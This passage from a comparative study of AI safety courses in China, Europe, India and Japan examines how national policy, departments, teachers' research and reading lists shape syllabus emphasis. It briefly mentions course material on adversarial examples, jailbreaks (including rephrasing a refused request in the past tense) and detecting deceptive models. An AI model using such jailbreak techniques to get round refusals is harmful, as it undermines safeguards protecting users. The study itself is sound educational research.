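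National policy affects course content most reliably when the policy itself is on the syllabus. For example, NPTEL learners study India's data protection act, and students at ENSTA Paris study European law.

### Which came first?

A policy can't have caused a course that already existed, so the table compares the earliest confirmed date of each of eight courses with the date of the policy that might seem the most obvious explanation for it.

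| Course | Earliest confirmed date | Possible explanation | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, Peking University | August 2024 | China's clause 5.8 | September 2024 |
| AI safety and attacks, Xi'an Jiaotong | Spring 2025 | China's clause 5.8 | September 2024 |
| Turing Seminar, ENS | 2022–23 | EU literacy duty | February 2025 |
| Safety in AI, Aachen | 2022 | EU literacy duty | February 2025 |
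| AI Safety, Tübingen | April 2026 | EU literacy duty | February 2025 |
| Responsible AI, Palakkad | Early 2022 | India's AI Safety Institute | January 2025 |
| Responsible and safe AI, IIIT Hyderabad | Spring 2024 | India's AI Safety Institute | January 2025 |
| AI applications and safety, Shibaura | 2024 | Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 |

Six of the eight courses came before the relevant national policy. The gap at Peking is only a month, but Yixin Zhu's page already described the course as an autumn class, so the teachers had planned it before TC260 published the clause.

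Policy could have led to the other two courses, but the evidence is weak. The Xi'an course may be older than its spring 2025 entry. Tübingen's course started after the literacy duty took effect, but the duty doesn't apply to what students learn.

Choosing different policies would change the table. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the ENS seminar began, and an EU expert group had published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019. NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, published principles for responsible AI in February 2021, a year before Palakkad taught a course with "responsible" in its name. These documents may have made the labels popular. A lecturer who needs a department's approval might well choose a phrase its members have already seen in a government report.

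But by 2021 China, India, Japan and the EU had all published something on AI ethics, so this argument could apply to almost any course that began later. Showing that a policy led to a course would require a document that connects the two, such as a grant agreement or a course proposal that cites the policy. The Torino module has such a connection, but none is confirmed for the eight courses in the table.

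The dates also can't show what happened after a course began. A policy adopted later might still help the course survive, for example by persuading a dean to replace a lecturer who left. It could also attract students, since someone who reads about a new national safety institute may be more likely to choose an elective on the subject.

Version 3.0 of China's framework includes a section on robots and other AI systems with bodies. It warns that adversarial examples, sensor interference and sudden changes in light could make them misjudge their surroundings. Ji Xiaoyu was already teaching very similar material at Zhejiang. Ji's first slides on attacks against cameras date from 2024, and the ten slides on robots were probably in use by June 2026, when students gave their final presentations. TC260 published version 3.0 three months later. Ji and the committee were most likely both following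 the same research.

### Teachers who write policy

Some teachers also influence governments. Balaraman Ravindran, who teaches the NPTEL course, chaired the committee that drafted India's 2025 governance guidelines. Both the course and the guidelines cover bias, accountability and loss of control, but the course first ran in 2024, more than a year before the guidelines, so they can't be the reason it included those topics.

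The guidelines also don't simply restate what Ravindran teaches, because the committee had other members and the ministry had its own priorities. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which a course on the dangers of AI would be more likely to debate than to adopt. Ravindran could bring the committee a practical sense of what Indian engineers already know about these risks and what they would need to learn.

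In France, CeSIA contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess several severe risks, including loss of control. Some of CeSIA's staff had been teaching about loss of control since the first ENS seminar. But nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including AI companies, took part in drafting the code, so any one group's effect on the text is hard to identify.

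Students can benefit from a teacher who helped draft the policy. Unlike a lecturer who has only the final text, that teacher can explain why a clause is vague, which company objected to an earlier version and what regulators gave up in return. But someone who has spent months defending a clause may find it hard to teach the case against it.

Peking and Tsinghua universities, which share the alignment course, were founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, unlike the British and Japanese institutes, which are government bodies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest call its creation a pivotal moment for China's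 governance of advanced AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025).

CnAISDA gives university researchers an audience they wouldn't reach through lectures. China's premier opened the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the head of a state-affiliated think tank used the session to warn that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

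CnAISDA's importance may not last. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, predicts that a new world AI organisation that China has proposed will replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The 2026 framework offers some support for this prediction, because its principle on international cooperation names the world organisation as a platform China should use but doesn't mention CnAISDA.

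CnAISDA's members do research and take part in international discussions, but the association isn't known to have written a syllabus or funded a course. A university may be a member without the teachers of the alignment course being involved. Its membership could still make it easier for their students to get an internship on AI safety or hear a speaker who advises the government.

Chinese researchers also help to write the framework. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list leading universities alongside companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the expert commentaries explaining version 2.0, and considered its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

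When researchers who contribute to a government framework also teach, similarities between the framework and their courses are weak evidence that the government shaped the teaching. A professor might lecture on loss of control, recommend that a committee add it to a list of risks, and then show students the published list as proof that the government takes the problem seriously. Anyone who compared only the list and the lecture slides would probably conclude the professor was following official policy.

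## Why some courses stress security, others ethics or alignment

National policy explains little about why one course spends its hours on attacks and another on fairness or loss of control. Other explanations are easier to test once the size of the differences is clear. Ten syllabuses from China, Europe, India and Japan have enough detail for a rough measurement, which puts each unit into one of five groups:

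- attack and defence
- fairness, privacy and explanation
- alignment and loss of control
- law and governance, including general ethics
- uses in particular sectors, such as medicine or hiring

Units that fit none of these, such as an introduction to neural networks, don't count towards the shares.

### One syllabus in full

The responsible AI course at IIT Palakkad is a good place to try the method, because its syllabus gives the hours for every unit.

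| Unit | Hours | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundamentals | 3 | Not counted |
| Introduction to responsible AI | 3 | Law and governance |
| Fairness and bias | 9 | Fairness, privacy and explanation |
| Interpretability and explanation | 9 | Fairness, privacy and explanation |
| Ethics and accountability | 3 | Law and governance |
| Privacy | 9 | Fairness, privacy and explanation |
| Three case studies | 6 | Uses in particular sectors |

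Fairness, privacy and explanation take up 27 of the 39 hours counted, or 69%. Law and governance take up 15%, and uses in particular sectors another 15%.

The privacy unit would also fit under attack and defence. Its first topic is "attack models", the ways someone might extract personal data, and its other three topics are ways to prevent this. Moving all nine hours would cut the share for fairness, privacy and explanation to 46% and raise the share for attack and defence from zero to 23%. If the attack models take a quarter of the unit, moving only them would make the shares 63% and 6%.

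The classification of the unit on ethics and accountability is also debatable, because the unit includes fairness assessment. Moving it would raise the largest group's share from 69% to 77%. The same group is largest in every case, so Palakkad's emphasis is clear, although the exact share depends on how the units are classified.

### Ten courses compared

The other syllabuses record time differently. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists topics without hours, so the table counts each topic equally. The NPTEL course outline, as copied in Class Central's catalogue entry *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, lists the weeks in pairs that often mix several subjects. The table divides each pair equally among the subject groups it covers. For weeks 7 and 8, for example, law, AGI and measuring bias each get two-thirds of a week.

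| Course | Part that counts | Attack and defence | Fairness, privacy, explanation | Alignment, loss of control | Law and governance | Sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, AI unit, 2026 | 78 of 121 slides | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BIMSA, Beijing, 2025 | 2 of 5 lectures | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| CentraleSupélec, Rennes, 2024–25 | 9 of 15 hours | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Saarland, LLM safety, 2025–26 | 11 of 13 sessions | 18% | 45% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
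| Freiburg, 2025–26 | 5 of 8 chapters | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| IIT Palakkad, 2022–23 | 39 of 42 hours | 0% | 69% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| NPTEL, 2024 | 10 of 12 weeks | 15% | 42% | 12% | 22% | 10% |
| IIT Kharagpur, 2026 | 11 of 17 topics | 18% | 27% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Shibaura, Tokyo, 2024 | 4 of 7 weeks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Institute of Science Tokyo, 2025 | 6 of 7 classes | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

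Courses in the same country can differ as much as courses on different continents. The two Japanese courses have no group in common, and the Rennes course resembles Zhejiang's more than Freiburg's.

Some of these results depend on how interpretability is classified. It counts as explanation here, but a teacher might cover it as a way to detect deceptive models, which would make it part of alignment. Du's Saarland seminar has one session on examining a model's internals. Counting that session as alignment would make alignment the seminar's largest group, at 45%, and reduce fairness, privacy and explanation to 36%. Doing the same with Kharagpur's two interpretability topics would raise alignment there to 73%. Kharagpur's 27% for fairness, privacy and explanation includes nothing on fairness itself, because the only other topic in that group is machine unlearning.

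The Beijing figures are the least reliable. BIMSA lists two titles for the fifth lecture, and if Alexey Zaytsev gave the lecture on alternatives to transformers, the figure for attack and defence would rise from 50% to 100%. The lecture on hallucinations isn't counted because it is about reliability, which none of the five groups covers. At Freiburg, three chapters aren't counted, including the one on safety engineering, and the opening chapter on catastrophic risks could reasonably go under governance.

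The choice of courses matters even more. The table covers these ten because each has a detailed published outline, and teachers who publish one may differ from those who don't. Ji Xiaoyu put more than 100 slides online at Zhejiang, while the alignment course at Peking University has a one-line description, so the table may make China look more focused on security than it is. The table also leaves out the ENS seminar in France because CeSIA gives the number of sessions but not their subjects.

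A unit's title may also differ from what happens in class, for example if a lecturer spends half of a session on "privacy" answering questions about deepfakes. Another person would sort some of the units differently. A gap of ten percentage points between two courses therefore means little, but a gap of 50 or more is much harder to attribute to these problems.

### The word for safety

Having one word for safety and security might encourage universities to teach both subjects together, or to treat AI safety as a branch of computer security, but language does not by itself determine what they teach. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Zhejiang applies the word to a unit that consists entirely of attacks and defences, while Chinese-speaking lecturers in Beijing teach alignment.

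French is a better test, because *sécurité de l'IA* is both the title of CentraleSupélec's Rennes course on attacks and part of the name of CeSIA, which teaches about loss of control. According to CeSIA, "safety" is usually translated as *sécurité* and "security" as *sûreté*. By that rule, the Rennes course would be called *sûreté de l'IA*.

German universities avoid the problem by using English titles, but their courses still differ. Aachen's "Safety in AI" includes verification, and none of its students worked on language models in 2022. Tübingen's "AI Safety" is mainly about language models.

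The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", probably has more effect on which courses people find than on what those courses stress. Someone who searches Chinese catalogues for *anquan* will find many security courses, and may conclude that AI safety in China means security. The search won't find a course with only "alignment" in its title.

### The department

Security departments tend to teach security. Xi'an Jiaotong's course on attacks, for example, comes from a school of cyber science. According to the Rennes course description, attacks on neural networks could weaken the systems that detect intruders and malicious software, a reason that would matter most to a security specialist.

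Two seminars at Saarland allow a closer comparison, because both covered language models in the same winter. Du is in the university's language science department, while Yang Zhang's "AI Safety" comes from CISPA, the information security centre. Six of the 14 scheduled talks in Zhang's seminar were about attacks through prompts and two were about alignment. In Du's seminar, two of the 11 sessions counted were about attacks and four were about alignment.

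This is what the department explanation predicts, but the numbers are small. If attacks were equally common in both seminars, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in CISPA's direction about one time in five. Zhang's students also helped choose their papers, and CISPA's description of the seminar is broader than the schedule. Another seminar there covers security, privacy, robustness and intellectual property (CISPA, 2026), so the centre's courses don't all have the same emphasis.

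Other courses match their departments less closely. The trustworthy AI course at TU Graz belongs to an institute of information security, but its main topics are monitoring classifiers for unfamiliar data, testing reinforcement learning systems and shielding them from unsafe actions, none of which requires an attacker. Freiburg's seminar comes from a robotics group but has no session on robots.

Kharagpur is the clearest counterexample. The course in the table and "AI and Ethics", which is mostly about fairness, come from the same department and share a teacher, Animesh Mukherjee.

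### The teacher's own research

The Zhejiang unit shows how much a teacher's research can shape a course. At least seven of Ji's 2026 slides cite a total of six papers that Ji co-wrote. The papers cover attacks on cameras, laser sensors and robots, but not data poisoning or model theft, for which Ji relies on other people's work. Ji's research therefore explains the choice of many examples better than it explains the outline, which covers standard attacks also found in Fudan's textbook.

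Yaodong Yang of Peking University specialises in value alignment and is executive director of a Center for AI Safety and Governance, according to the university. That background fits the title of the course Yang teaches with Yixin Zhu, though Zhu's one-line description of the course doesn't confirm that its contents match.

Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the Tübingen course's three teachers, has worked on both attacks and alignment. In slides from September 2025, he describes a doctorate on robustness followed by two years on the safety of language models (Andriushchenko, 2025). The slides begin with a picture that a model labels a cat with 92% confidence and, after a tiny change, a vending machine with 99% confidence. They then cover language models' safety training, including a paper on whether models that refuse a dangerous request still refuse when someone rephrases it in the past tense.

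In both examples, training fails on a slightly different input, so a researcher can move from one to the other without changing fields. The University of Tübingen's module covers adversarial examples and jailbreaks as well as the supervision of very capable systems, so calling it only a security course or only an alignment course would be misleading.

The best evidence for this explanation is the nearly identical seminars at Leiden and Aachen, since Holger Hoos has worked at both universities. The seminars have different labels and are in different countries, so a shared teacher explains their similarity better than language, national policy or the label does.

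But some people teach a subject because they want to learn it, as Ponnurangam Kumaraguru did in Hyderabad. His course included a module on AGI, which you wouldn't predict from his doctorate on phishing. One researcher can also teach quite different versions of the subject, as Mukherjee's two courses show.

### The imported reading list

Freiburg's seminar follows Dan Hendrycks's American textbook chapter by chapter, so the 60% for alignment and 40% for governance in the table reflect the book's contents. If Freiburg had chosen Fudan's textbook instead, nearly every session would have been about attacks and defences.

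The first ENS seminar also relied on an imported list, from AGI Safety Fundamentals. But imported reading doesn't always lead a course to focus on alignment. IIT Palakkad's course, for example, lists two textbooks by European authors. Virginia Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* has the same main title as the course, and Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* divides its subject much as the course's interpretability unit does. The Rennes course is about attacks, and one of the two books on its list is about adversarial machine learning.

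A reading list can't fully explain a course's emphasis, because somebody has to choose the list. Sahely Bhadra may have planned a course on responsible AI and then looked for suitable books. The list probably influences a course most when the teachers are new to the subject, because they have less material of their own. Freiburg's robotics researchers could adopt a whole book, while Ji already had six papers to teach from.

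In these cases, a course's emphasis seems to come mainly from the teacher's research if the teacher has worked on AI safety, and from the reading list if not. The department also has some influence, but this is hard to separate from the teacher's because a security department mostly hires people who study attacks. A university could learn more by having a new lecturer from the same department teach the course and comparing the syllabuses.

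### China security, Europe ethics, India responsibility?

A common summary of the field is that courses stress security in China, ethics in Europe and responsibility in India. A search found no named author who makes all three claims, but parts of the summary have published support. Dana and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI ethics research was "more academically anchored" in France than AI safety research, and that professors could therefore teach AI ethics and get support more easily. They were describing only France, and they were raising money to promote AI safety there.

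Phan and colleagues similarly say that course descriptions in Japan "tend to be ethics-forward and literacy-focused". But they compared only three Japanese offerings and had a reason to look for a gap, since they were presenting a course to fill it. Their course now contradicts the generalisation, because all its weeks counted in the table above are about alignment.

In China, the courses at Zhejiang and Xi'an support the summary, but Peking's alignment course and the ethicist's lecture on alignment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University contradict it.

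The claim about Europe is the weakest. ENSTA Paris teaches bias, law and human control, but the Rennes course is entirely about attacks. Chalmers' *AISec* (2026) describes a 7.5-credit Swedish doctoral course on securing AI systems and using AI for security. In Switzerland, EPFL's *Agentic-Systems Security* is an annual seminar on the security of AI agents. Politecnico di Torino's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* is mostly about hardware faults, which are neither ethics nor security.

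India fits this pattern best, at least in its course titles. Palakkad, NPTEL, IIT Delhi and IIT Madras all have courses with "responsible" in the name, and at Palakkad the contents match the title. Kharagpur's course doesn't fit, and neither does the campus course taught by Kumaraguru, who leaves fairness and privacy to a colleague. A course's date may matter as well as its country, since Palakkad's course is older than ChatGPT and Kharagpur's syllabus is from 2026, when far more research on aligning language models was available to teach.

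A rough test of the whole summary is to use it to guess the largest group in each of the eight courses in the table from China, Europe and India. If either "fairness, privacy and explanation" or "law and governance" counts as "ethics" in Europe, the guesses are right for Zhejiang, Saarland, Palakkad and NPTEL, wrong for Rennes, Freiburg and Kharagpur, and half right for BIMSA, where two groups tie. Guessing "fairness, privacy and explanation" for every course, regardless of geography, would get three right.

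Region therefore helps explain the emphasis of the Zhejiang course and half of the BIMSA course. Even its apparent success with Saarland is doubtful, because few students would describe the five sessions behind it as a course in ethics. They cover extracting personal data, unlearning, examining a model's internals, tracing outputs to training data, and detecting hate speech.
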